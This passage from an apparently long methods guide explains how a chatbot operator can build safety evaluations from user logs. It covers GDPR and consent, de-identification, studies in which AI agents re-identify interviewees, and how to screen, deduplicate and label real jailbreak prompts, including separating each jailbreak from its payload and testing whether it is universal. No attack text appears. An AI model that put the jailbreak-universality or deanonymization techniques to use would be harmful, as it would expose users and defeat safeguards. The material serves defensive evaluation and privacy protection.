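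The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. Much depends on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and in the board's view a notice that meets the transparency rules does not by itself create that expectation. A safety evaluation has a good case because users benefit from a safer model and the operator needs only a failure rate from the sampled conversations. The need for the data is easiest to show for the random sample, because the operator cannot use invented conversations to measure what share of real traffic invites harassment. It is harder to show for the curated set, because the operator could often rewrite a prompt without the private details and keep it just as difficult.

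Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion, politics, ethnic origin and sexuality, all common subjects in chats. Legitimate interests alone are not enough to use this information, so the operator needs explicit consent or one of a few exceptions, including some research uses that EU or national law provides for. A user can consent to the use of information about their own illness but not about their sister's.

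Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. In a case brought by Meta, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that users of an online service do this only if they knowingly choose to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. Sending a link to three colleagues would not meet that standard, but ticking ChatGPT's former box to make a chat discoverable might.

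The GDPR also treats scientific research, with suitable safeguards, as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. An academic study of model failures fits that description more easily than a company's routine test of its next product, and using the word "research" in the operator's notice may not be enough to qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests for AI development, with an unconditional right to object. Unless such a change is in force, the existing test applies.

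### Platform terms and dataset licences

A forum or chatbot company can restrict the collection of conversations even when the people who wrote them would not mind. Reddit's user agreement forbids unauthorised automated collection, and Discord's terms forbid scraping without written consent. LMArena takes a perpetual licence over what its users type and forbids everyone else to scrape its website.

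US courts have treated breaching such terms separately from computer crime. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the main anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles, but later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had collected users' posts without authorisation. An operator that wants newer jailbreaks than those in JailbreakHub should ask the forums for access rather than assume it may reuse anything it can read.

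Using someone else's dataset does not remove the legal difficulty. The *sharetrawl* maintainers review each access request by hand. Recipients must agree not to identify anyone or redistribute the files, and to respect the terms of the services where the chats took place. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid automated extraction of data from its products. A recipient who meets every condition may still hold text whose original collection a platform might dispute. The maintainers note that their licence covers the compilation and the labels, and that the original platforms' terms still apply to the conversations.

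The *sharetrawl* licence is also non-commercial, a condition that comes from ShareChat. The operator had considered using the defamation cases in *sharetrawl* for part of its curated set. Testing a product it sells may well be commercial use, so the operator should get written permission first or leave those cases out. A university group studying the same model would have less to worry about.

### When a court orders disclosure

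Even careful permissions do not determine who will eventually read a log. The *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case and proposed searching for the relevant ones instead. Judge Wang refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Nobody asked the users, but the courts considered their privacy and thought that de-identification and an order restricting access protected it sufficiently.

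For several months of 2025, an earlier order in the same case required OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. A chatbot company can therefore promise to delete conversations only when the law allows it, and should tell users so before they agree. Litigation is also a reason to keep fewer conversations. If the operator needs about 101,000 conversations for its two evaluations, keeping the other 899,000 indefinitely puts the people who wrote them at risk of disclosure for little benefit. Once the operator expects a lawsuit, it may no longer be allowed to delete them.

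### Removal requests

The *sharetrawl* maintainers publish a removal procedure for people who appear in a conversation or hold rights in it. The person opens a discussion on the dataset's Community tab and gives the address of the shared chat. At the next weekly update, the maintainers remove the conversation and erase the dataset's version history, so that nobody can recover the conversation from an earlier release. They keep only a hash of the address, a code that lets them recognise the address again without storing it. Recipients have agreed to delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed.

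This is better than removing a row and leaving it in last month's version, but it has weaknesses. The Community tab is public, so a request can draw attention to the chat its author wants to hide. Anyone making a request should first delete the shared link at the chatbot company. Someone named in another person's chat is unlikely to know its address, or that the chat exists. The dataset's page showed 626 downloads in one month, so the last step depends on many recipients acting on a notice.

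Donors can use ShareLM's removal form to request the removal of their own conversations, proving authorship with the random user number that the plug-in assigned at installation. Anyone can also use the form to report another person's conversation for breaking the terms, for instance by including identifying details. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that someone has very likely saved an old version of any conversation already released.

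The operator's task is easier as long as its conversations stay inside the company. If people who contributed 2% of the million conversations withdraw within a year, the random sample of 100,000 loses about 2,000. This hardly affects its precision if those who withdraw resemble those who stay. The curated set of 1,000 loses about 20 on average, but could lose many more if one prolific attacker contributed much of it and withdrew. Removals also make old results harder to repeat exactly.

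When a person withdraws consent, the operator has to find every copy of their conversations, but de-identification removes the account number that links those copies to the person. Operators usually solve this by giving each conversation a random number and keeping the list that matches these numbers to accounts in a separate system that the evaluation team cannot access. As long as that list exists, the logs remain personal data for the operator.

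### The permission record

Because a single "yes" can't convey any of this, the operator should keep a separate permission record for each conversation, like the following one for the landlord letter.

| Field | Entry for conversation 481207 |
|---|---|
| Notice | Research notice, third version, in English, with a saved copy of the screen |
| Agreement | User ticked an empty box on 2 February 2026; refusal would not have affected the service |
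| Permitted uses | Internal safety evaluation and human grading |
| Uses not permitted | Training, outside evaluators, publication |
| Account and mode | Personal account, ordinary chat, no attachments |
| Legal ground for the user | Consent under the GDPR |
| Other people | Landlord: legitimate interests; remove name and address before grading |
| Sensitive subjects | None found |
| Withdrawal | None; last checked on the day of sampling |
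| Copies | Random sample of 100,000; no outside recipients |
| Court order to preserve | None |

The saved screen matters because companies rewrite their notices. A tenant who agreed to the third version has not agreed to publication if the operator only adds it in the fourth. The entry on training protects both the tenant and the test, because the team preparing the next model can see from it that this conversation must be left out.

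Material from outside the company needs some different entries: the address where the collector found it, the date they found it, the dataset's licence, the platform's terms on that date, and any removal notices since. If the operator cannot fill in the permitted uses, it should leave the conversation out of both evaluations.

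## Removing personal information and testing whether people can still be identified

The permission record for the landlord letter requires the operator to remove the landlord's name and address before anyone grades the conversation. The operator needs software to do this for thousands of conversations, and the software makes mistakes. Even text without names can contain enough detail for a stranger to identify someone.

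### The usual procedure

De-identification usually starts with entity recognition, in which a program marks the names of people, places and organisations so that another step can delete or replace them. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used Presidio, Microsoft's free toolkit for finding and masking personal data, with the language software spaCy and custom rules. They also removed phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. They name ten languages that the procedure covered, but the dataset contains 68.

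A secret scanner then searches for passwords and access keys, which programmers often paste into a chat along with their code. The operator also has to deal with the metadata, for example by replacing the user's network address with a hash and shortening "14 March 2026, 09:12" to "March 2026". Country and language can usually stay, but a rare combination of the two may match very few people.

Finally, people or a model read some of the cleaned conversations to find anything the earlier steps missed. Suppose 10,000 of the operator's 100,000 sampled conversations contain a real person's name and the software catches 95% of them. Names then remain in 500 conversations, and an auditor who reads 1,000 at random should find about five. If the auditor finds none, the share of conversations that still contain names could be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 300 conversations.

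### What the software misses

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) checked WildChat for personal information that remained after its creators had run Microsoft's Presidio on it. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per IP address, and searched them with a different Microsoft detector. They found personal information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People who want a translation may paste in a whole letter or certificate, including other people's details. Presidio had often missed information in an unusual format.

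Across all tasks, the detector marked something as personal information in more than 70% of queries. That figure overstates the danger, because it includes organisation names and people's names in stories, many of them probably fictional. The detector also mislabelled some strings. None of those it marked as international bank account numbers were correct, but most were access tokens for online services, which can be just as damaging to publish. The team discarded the passport category because it had many errors, although one of the marked strings was a real passport number.

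Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive subject that a search for identifiers would miss, such as drug use or sexual preferences. GPT-4 assigned these labels, and the team found them about 87% accurate when checking by hand. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, WildChat's creators removed more data after the team contacted them, so these rates describe an early version of the dataset.

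Detectors can also remove too much. If the operator masks every name, a request for a story about two invented detectives becomes a request about two placeholders, and the new model may answer it differently.

### Why hashed addresses still join conversations

A hash hides a network address, but the same address always produces the same code, so anyone with the dataset can see when two conversations came from the same connection. WildChat's public files also include request headers, which give the browser version and the languages it accepts. These rarely change because they belong to the device, so they help separate people who share a connection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could combine the hashes and headers to link a user's conversations.

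*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) groups WildChat conversations by user, using hashed IP addresses and headers, then drops users with fewer than ten sessions, leaving about 220,000 conversations. The grouping is imperfect because everyone in an office or university may share one address. Hicke and Tomlinson, who grouped by hashed address alone, removed 3,099 hashes that probably belonged to shared networks and accounted for 677,000 conversations. They still advise caution about results for individual users.

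Joining a user's conversations is a privacy problem because details that wouldn't identify the user separately might do so together. For example, a user might mention their profession in one chat, their town in another and an illness in a third.

The operator should leave addresses, hashes and headers out of anything it shares, and give each conversation its own random number. Outsiders then can't tell whether 50 failures came from 50 people or from one automated client, but the operator can count failures per account internally and publish that figure instead.

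### Inferring, linking and naming

Studies of re-identification count different things as success: inferring a trait, such as a user's country; linking texts by the same writer without naming anyone (linkage); or proposing a name that seems to fit. A proposed identification is confirmed only when someone checks it against a known answer.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella had a model guess people's traits from their donated ChatGPT histories. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (2026), Pham, Sheils and colleagues tried to link conversations by their writing and content. Several other teams worked on interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Li was the first, in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*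 (2026). Lermen, Swanson and colleagues followed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and also tested profiles from the forum Hacker News.

Anthropic's interviews don't include the participants' names, so nobody outside the company can be certain that a match is right. Wen and Li therefore generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people whose names they knew (*AGENTDOXX*, 2026). Ko, Jeong and colleagues tested real ChatGPT conversations from their own research group (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026).

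| Study | Material | Result | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Garimella | Histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users | Country and gender usually right, age about half the time | Inference |
| Pham and colleagues | 172,509 WildChat conversations | Up to about 10% of users with a known history linked | Linkage |
| Li | 24 Anthropic interviews that mention publications | 6 matched to publications | Proposed identification |
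| Lermen and colleagues | 33 Anthropic interviews about past research | 9 judged correct | Proposed identification |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 Anthropic interviews | 43 matched consistently | Proposed identification |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | Best AI agent named 48% | Confirmed identification |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles | 226 named correctly | Confirmed identification |
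| Ko and colleagues | 30 masked ChatGPT conversations | 1 person named correctly | Confirmed identification |

Zaman and Garimella's donors lived in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers first removed messages in which people directly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model, then guessed the donors' country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The researchers measured its performance with F1, which combines how often the guesses are right with what share of each group's members the model finds; a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common group.

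The country score may partly reflect place names and other named entities left in the text, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed them before this test. Writing in Portuguese is also a strong clue that someone is Brazilian. The errors were uneven across groups. The model took 165 of the 360 women for men and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group, so it exposed some people and misdescribed others. Each donor had written about a thousand messages on average, so the scores are weak evidence of what the model could infer from a single two-message conversation.

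Pham and colleagues selected WildChat conversations, then treated the latest quarter as anonymous and the earlier ones as known histories. They counted a user as linked if they correctly matched at least one of that user's anonymous conversations. At the setting that linked about 10% of the users with a known history, they also wrongly matched 10% of the users without one. With 1,000 users in each group, that would mean about 100 people linked correctly and another 100 linked to a stranger, so a match on its own would be weak evidence. Random guessing linked at most 1%. The linking rate was 50% to 75% for programmers using coding agents, but only about 30 of them had a known history.

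The scientists in Anthropic's interviews were easier to identify than most chatbot users, because the interviewer had asked them to describe a recent project in detail. Li checked the six matches by comparing the interviews with the publications. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which point to one person, while a paper with several authors leaves several candidates. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of the eleven names their agent proposed, and say nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either study. Ko and colleagues also matched six scientists but don't know whether they are the same six as Li's.

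Li reported the results to Anthropic and suggested taking the dataset down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the dataset's description to make the consent clearer. Each of Li's attempts to identify a participant cost less than 50 cents, and participants who agreed to the release might still not have expected a machine to find their names so cheaply.

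The confirmed results are more reliable, but they come from unusual people. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. Lermen and colleagues removed those links for the test, but they say people who post them are much easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms. Wen and Li took their subjects from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and answer questions. About 30% of the subjects were journalists or filmmakers, and Wen and Li warn against applying the results to the general population.

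The single case from Ko and colleagues most closely resembles an operator's logs. A model picked 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916 sessions, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. An agent that read all 30 together correctly named one member of a group of at most 12 possible users. The researchers say this shows that such identification can happen but cannot show how often it does.

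Length probably makes a large difference to how easily someone can be identified. In Wen and Li's interviews, the interviewee's answers come to about 800 words, while the median WildChat conversation that Pham and colleagues used contains 45 words from the user. Most of the operator's conversations are therefore likely to be much safer than an interview. The exceptions are conversations that include details such as a pasted CV or a long account of a dispute at work.

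An AI grader could also identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. When asked only for ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 matched that person in 46 of 60 cases and GPT-5 in 8. The operator's grader can decide whether a reply is harassment without web access or account records, so it should not have them.

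### What each remedy costs the evaluation

The simplest remedy is to remove or change more of the text. Wen and Li compared several ways of doing this on 143 interviews that at least one AI system had already identified. They averaged the success rates of 12 combinations of model and settings.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average success in naming the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
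| Masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Swapping details for plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking with Presidio, at least one of the 12 models still named the person in 85.3% of the interviews. False details worked better, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Pham and colleagues tested one tool that changes writing style and another that removes identifiers and verbal habits, and neither meaningfully changed how many users they could link. Both tools left the subject matter in place, and a single recognisable conversation was enough to link a user.

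Changing the text can also change what the evaluation measures. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) looks for the least revealing version of a prompt that a model can still answer well. In its WildChat results for one model, this meant deleting 135 of 152 names but only three of six pieces of health information. Answer quality is not quite the right standard for a safety test, because the edits may change whether the model refuses. A model might refuse to help frighten a named landlord at a real address but agree to help frighten "[PERSON]", or the reverse.

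The operator can measure how much rewriting changes the results before it shares anything. About 300 of its 100,000 sampled conversations invite harassment, and the new model fails in 60 of them. If the model fails in only 45 after rewriting, anyone who uses the rewritten prompts will underestimate the failure rate by a quarter. Realistic invented names will probably distort the results less than placeholders. The operator should publish the failure rate from the original text and state how much the rate from the rewritten version differs.

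#### Synthetic prompts and differential privacy

Another option is to publish artificial prompts that resemble the real ones. A generator trained on real conversations can repeat parts of them, however, so artificial text is not automatically private. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data, and a procedure M that uses some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

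P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on anyone's data. At ε = 1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 250, the limit is a factor of more than 10^108, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

A count needs little added noise if each person can affect it only slightly. Suppose the operator lets each user contribute at most one conversation to its count of 60 failures. To reach ε = 1, it adds random noise that changes the count by no more than 3 in 95% of cases. Sampling uncertainty is already about ±15, so this noise hardly matters. If each user could contribute ten conversations, the noise would grow to about ±30. Each further count also weakens the protection. If one person's data can affect 20 counts, each published at ε = 1, the total ε for that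 person is 20.

Text is much harder to protect. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) reports results for rewriting Reddit posts about mental health at ε values from 250 to 1,500. With one existing method, the posts' coherence score fell from 0.39 to 0.18 at ε = 250 and to 0.32 at ε = 1,500. These ε values apply to rewriting one text at a time, so they are not directly comparable with an ε for a whole dataset, but values this high give a negligible formal guarantee in either case. *DP-RFT* (2026) instead trains a generator to produce new text, and includes examples based on WildChat at ε = 1.

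Even a good generator of synthetic prompts would suit only some safety tests. Differential privacy at a low ε limits how much the output depends on any one person, so a jailbreak that only one user has tried should rarely appear, yet the curated adversarial set needs such prompts. A representative sample needs the right share of conversations that invite harassment (0.3%), which the generator may not reproduce. Synthetic prompts are more useful for letting outsiders test their software before they apply to work with the real data.

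#### Publishing only totals, or controlling access

Publishing only aggregate results, as Williams and colleagues did, does not limit the operator's own evaluation, since its staff can still use the full text. But outsiders cannot check the grader. In the earlier example, the grader counted 154 failures when there were 60, and nobody could discover this error from a published total alone.

Totals can also expose people if the groups are small. If the operator counted its 60 failures by country and week, across 50 countries and 12 weeks, there would be 600 groups, and most of those with any failures would contain just one. The operator should merge small groups before publishing, even though readers will learn less about particular countries.

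With controlled access, approved outsiders run their models and graders on the operator's computers and take away only results the operator has checked. This preserves the original wording and lets outsiders inspect the labels. But it takes staff time, excludes people the operator does not approve and makes it hard for others to repeat the work independently. Wen and Li chose a version of this for their artificial interviews. Instead of releasing the transcripts, they are designing a hosted service for researchers.

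For the random sample, the operator should publish totals and let a few outside evaluators check the grader under controlled access. Few outsiders need their own copy of 100,000 mostly harmless conversations. Sharing text is easier to justify for the curated set, because the exact wording matters and there are only 1,000 prompts to check.

### The test before anyone outside sees the data

Lermen and colleagues suggest that, before releasing a dataset, researchers use AI agents to test whether people can be identified from it. The operator should do this before granting controlled access as well as before publication. It should first remove every conversation whose permission record rules out sharing, including the landlord letter. It should then test the exact files that outsiders would receive, with all their dates and labels, because text that doesn't identify anyone on its own can do so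 when combined with a precise time and place.

The testers should not have helped remove the personal information. Two of them read all 1,000 curated prompts and look for leftover identifiers, access keys and descriptions that could fit only a few people. They also try to tell which prompts came from the same account. Then they test whether the strongest AI agent available can name anyone.

That last step is risky because the agent's web searches send details from the conversations to a search company. The operator should either use a search service that has agreed not to keep the queries or limit this step to users who have volunteered for it. The operator's lawyers should also confirm that "internal safety evaluation" in the permission record covers trying to identify people.

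An operator has an advantage over most of the researchers above because it already knows many of the identities. A custodian outside the test team can compare each proposed name with the account records. For people mentioned in a conversation, such as a landlord, the custodian can check the original text. The testers never see the correct identities. The custodian records each attempt as confirmed, wrong, unresolved or without a name, and reports linkages separately. Wrong names also matter because a stranger could be blamed for someone else's confession. In the Hacker News test, the agent named the wrong person 25 times.

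The operator should set the rule for passing before the test begins. One confirmed identification should stop the release. The operator then removes the prompt that made the identification possible, searches for others with the same weakness, cleans the set again and has new testers repeat the test. If they also identify someone, the text should stay inside the company.

Passing a re-identification test is valid only for the tools and public information available when it was run. Li points out that more of the scientists may become identifiable as they publish the work they described. The operator should repeat the test when much stronger agents appear, and should prefer forms of access it can withdraw.

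## Finding, sorting and labelling adversarial prompts

The operator wants to draw as much of its curated adversarial set as it can from its own logs, but nobody has marked which of the million conversations contain an attack. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 17,000 hours. The operator therefore screens everything with a fast classifier, has a stronger grader score what passes, removes near-duplicates and separates each jailbreak from its payload. People then check the result and sample the rejected conversations to look for missed attacks.

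### What to look for

Standard classifiers such as OpenAI's moderation tool look for toxic content, and most toxic messages are not jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a dataset for testing jailbreak detectors and took its harmless messages from WildChat. To check these messages for attacks, they had an open model answer each one, then read the 1,200 messages whose answers OpenAI's tool flagged. Only 54 of these (4.5%) were jailbreaks. Similarly, only 1,173 of the 14,998 flagged conversations in *sharetrawl* have a jailbreak label.

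Treating toxicity and jailbreaking as the same thing can lead to doubtful conclusions. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) pooled 2.2 million public conversations. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text scored as toxic, whatever the user intended. They found 36,288 jailbreaks, which were barely more complex than ordinary conversations, and concluded that users have reached a ceiling of sophistication. But many of these conversations may be plain requests for sexual stories that the model granted, so the result is weak evidence about deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

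The operator should therefore label each property separately. The landlord letter shows why a single "harmful" label would not be enough.

| Label | Question for the grader | Landlord letter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Does the user ask for something the rules forbid? | Disputed: "frightening" may mean firm or threatening |
| Jailbreak | Does the message try to switch off refusals? | No |
| Scope | Could the jailbreak carry other harmful requests? | Not applicable |
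| Response | Did the old model comply or refuse? | Complied |
| Failure | Did the reply break the rules? | Depends on the draft |

*ToxicChat*, an early labelled set of real chat messages, has separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking, but people who use the dataset often merge them. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), for example, counts a message as harmful if either label is positive. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes some disagreement with the dataset's labels to this merging, especially when a model refuses a jailbreak, since the message is an attack but the conversation contains no failure.

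### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 of the operator's million conversations contain a jailbreak. This is a much lower rate than in WildChat, but plausible for a service that requires an account. A classifier's recall is the share of real jailbreaks that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real jailbreaks. If π is the share of conversations that contain a jailbreak,

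precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

With 95% recall, the classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 jailbreaks. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate on the other 999,000 conversations.

| False positive rate | Jailbreaks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

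If each flagged conversation takes one minute to read, reading them all takes about 182 hours at a false positive rate of 1% and about 32 hours at 0.1%. Better recall hardly improves precision, which would be only 9.1% at a 1% false positive rate even if the classifier caught every jailbreak.

Published test results rarely show this problem because their test sets contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. The *ToxicChat* test used in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* has 362 harmful messages and 2,491 safe ones. The classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have 93% precision on that mix, compared with 9% in the operator's logs.

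Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same weakness in evaluations of a related kind of software, which detects when planted instructions have taken over an AI agent. In the eleven evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they tested scored a random attacked session above a random normal one 88% of the time. But with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised about 12 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the share of normal sessions that resembled attacks moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. An operator whose users write a lot of crime fiction should likewise expect more false alarms than one whose users mostly ask about spreadsheets, even with the same classifier.

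In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use a language model to label rule-breaking posts at Pinterest. Because violations are rare there too, they adjust the model's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. This suits a final grader, but recall matters more for the initial screen, which only has to reduce the number of candidates.

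### Screening in two stages

A classifier that misses most toxic messages at its recommended threshold can still be useful for screening at a much lower one. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled first messages that people had sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Google's toxicity classifier Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages in their test. The researchers instead used it to exclude messages that scored below about 0.04 from manual labelling. In a trial, this missed one of 48 toxic messages and saved about 60% of the labelling work. With so few toxic examples, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%. Nobody will be able to repeat this step exactly after Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

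A second lightweight classifier can find attacks that the first one misses. Zhao and colleagues ran two on WildChat's user turns. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12% of them and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%. At least one tool flagged 10.46% of turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. The team read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. Requiring both tools to agree would have discarded nearly two thirds of the flagged turns, including many correct flags. The operator should pass a conversation to the next stage if either classifier flags it, and let the stronger grader filter out the extra false alarms.

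The first screen can use a low threshold if the second stage is good. In *sharetrawl*, a small model gave each conversation a harm score, and a larger model from another company examined everything that scored 5 or more. The small model passed about 92,000 of the 243,997 conversations, roughly six times as many as the larger model flagged.

Suppose the operator's stronger grader also has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes are independent of the screen's. The screen passes 10,940 conversations, and the grader keeps about 900 of the 950 jailbreaks and 100 of the 9,990 false alarms among them, which raises precision from 9% to 90%.

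The result depends on the grader's mistakes being unrelated to the screen's. If the grader repeats half of the screen's false alarms and judges the rest independently, about 5,000 false alarms remain and precision is 15%. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and describes two prompts to one model as "one detector with extra latency". The operator should choose a grader from a different family, or at least measure how many known false alarms both models flag. The screen and the grader should both run on the operator's own computers, since its users have not agreed to let outside evaluators see their conversations.

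### Removing repeated attacks

The roughly 900 jailbreaks that remain after both stages will include many copies of the same prompts. In WildChat, one prompt made up about 40% of the recorded uses of the seven well-known jailbreaks, and its users sent it an average of 18 times each. If the operator filled its 1,000 places at random from such uses, about 400 would go to that prompt.

Repeated prompts also affect the score. Zhao and colleagues report how often each of the seven prompts led to a reply that a classifier flagged. The average success rate is 52% if every use counts equally, 55% if each prompt counts once, and 44% if prompts are weighted by how many people used them. The last figure is lower because the prompt with the most users worked only 16% of the time. All three averages are legitimate, but only the second describes how well a model resists a range of attacks.

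The operator can remove exact copies automatically and group near-copies by the similarity of their wording. These steps will not catch one person sending many different messages on the same theme. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), a study of when models choose to end conversations, found 728 WildChat conversations about fish dying in one absurd way and suggests that a single user wrote them all. The operator should also limit how many prompts one account can contribute, perhaps to five. It should record how many conversations and accounts used each prompt before deleting the copies, so that it still knows which attacks are common. These rules apply only to the curated set, not to the random sample.

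### Separating the jailbreak from its payload

Two people may send the same universal jailbreak with different harmful requests, and a comparison of whole messages may treat these as different attacks. Piet and colleagues had a small language model replace the harmful request in each prompt with a placeholder and return the request separately. The model did this correctly about 95% of the time. At that rate it would split about 45 of the operator's 900 prompts wrongly, so a person should check the results. The operator can then search for duplicates again, comparing only the jailbreak text.

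Grouping similar tactics can shrink a collection considerably. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) started with 16,850 messages from WildChat and the LMSYS data that had drawn harmful replies from a lightly trained model. The researchers read about 200 of them to list tactics, then had GPT-4 separate the request from the tactics in the rest. This yielded about 105,000 mentions of tactics, which the researchers reduced to about 5,700 distinct tactics by grouping similar descriptions.

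Piet and colleagues relabelled prompts from JailbreakHub because a prompt labelled as a jailbreak is not necessarily universal. They began with 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks, and do not explain why this is more than twice the 1,405 that Shen's team reported. Removing duplicates left 2,674.

| Step | Prompts | Kept as universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded by keyword as role-play written for one explicit scenario | 1,036 | 0 |
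| Selected by phrases common in universal jailbreaks, then read | 318 | 223 |
| Read and sorted into six categories | 1,320 | 715 |
| Total | 2,674 | 938 |

The paper's text gives the total number of prompts as 900, but its category figures add up to 938. By either count, only about a third were usable universal jailbreaks. The others included ordinary prompts, instructions to readers, and harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. At the same rate, the 1,405 prompts the operator planned to draw on would yield fewer than 500 usable jailbreaks.

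Only 72 of the universal jailbreaks came with a harmful request, or payload. The team attached a different payload to each of the others so that a detector could not succeed by memorising common requests. An operator testing how well a chatbot resists attacks should instead combine every jailbreak with the same set of payloads. Otherwise, one jailbreak may look stronger than another only because its request was milder. Combining 100 jailbreaks with ten payloads would produce 1,000 prompts, but many would share a jailbreak, so the operator should also report results for each jailbreak.

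Piet and colleagues also automated a check for universality. They combined each suspected jailbreak with ten requests for different kinds of harm, and counted it as universal if the replies covered at least five kinds. A long explicit story usually fails this check because the model keeps writing the same sort of content whatever request the team inserts. But the result depends on which model answers. If a strong model refuses, a jailbreak that works on weaker models could look harmless.

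### Having people check the labels

Reviewers work faster when similar conversations appear together. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that filters for conversations with harmful replies, groups them by similarity and plots them alongside 666 known jailbreaks. A reviewer can open a conversation, follow it message by message and compare any message with the nearest known jailbreak. This helps with attacks spread over several messages, which a classifier that checks one message at a time may miss. But a search that starts from harmful replies overlooks attacks that the model refused, and some of those may work on its successor.

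Two or three people should assign the final labels to each prompt without seeing one another's answers. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 1,725 pairs of prompts and replies, took the majority label, and removed items on which no two agreed. They then had GPT-4 label the set and inspected the items where its answer differed from the majority label. Lin and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion instead. Removing disputed items makes the test cleaner but also easier, so the operator should keep them in a separate group, which would probably include the landlord letter.

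If people cannot check every label, they can start with those the automatic grader is least sure about. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that this reduced the errors among the remaining automatic labels for every model tested, though much more for some than for others. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, so people should also check a random sample of the labels the grader is sure about.

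#### Reporting agreement

The percentage of items on which labellers agree can be misleading when attacks are rare. Two people who marked every message as harmless would agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more labellers. WildChat's two classifiers gave the same answer on 93% of user turns, because both left most turns unflagged. They would have agreed on about 87% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.49.

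In a trial on 720 messages, Lin and colleagues reported 96.11% agreement between labellers, with 7.22% of messages toxic. If that figure is an average over pairs of labellers, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.71. Rao and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for whether a prompt is harmful, 0.50 for whether a reply is harmful, and 0.72 for whether the model refused, so people evidently find it easier to recognise a refusal than to agree on harm.

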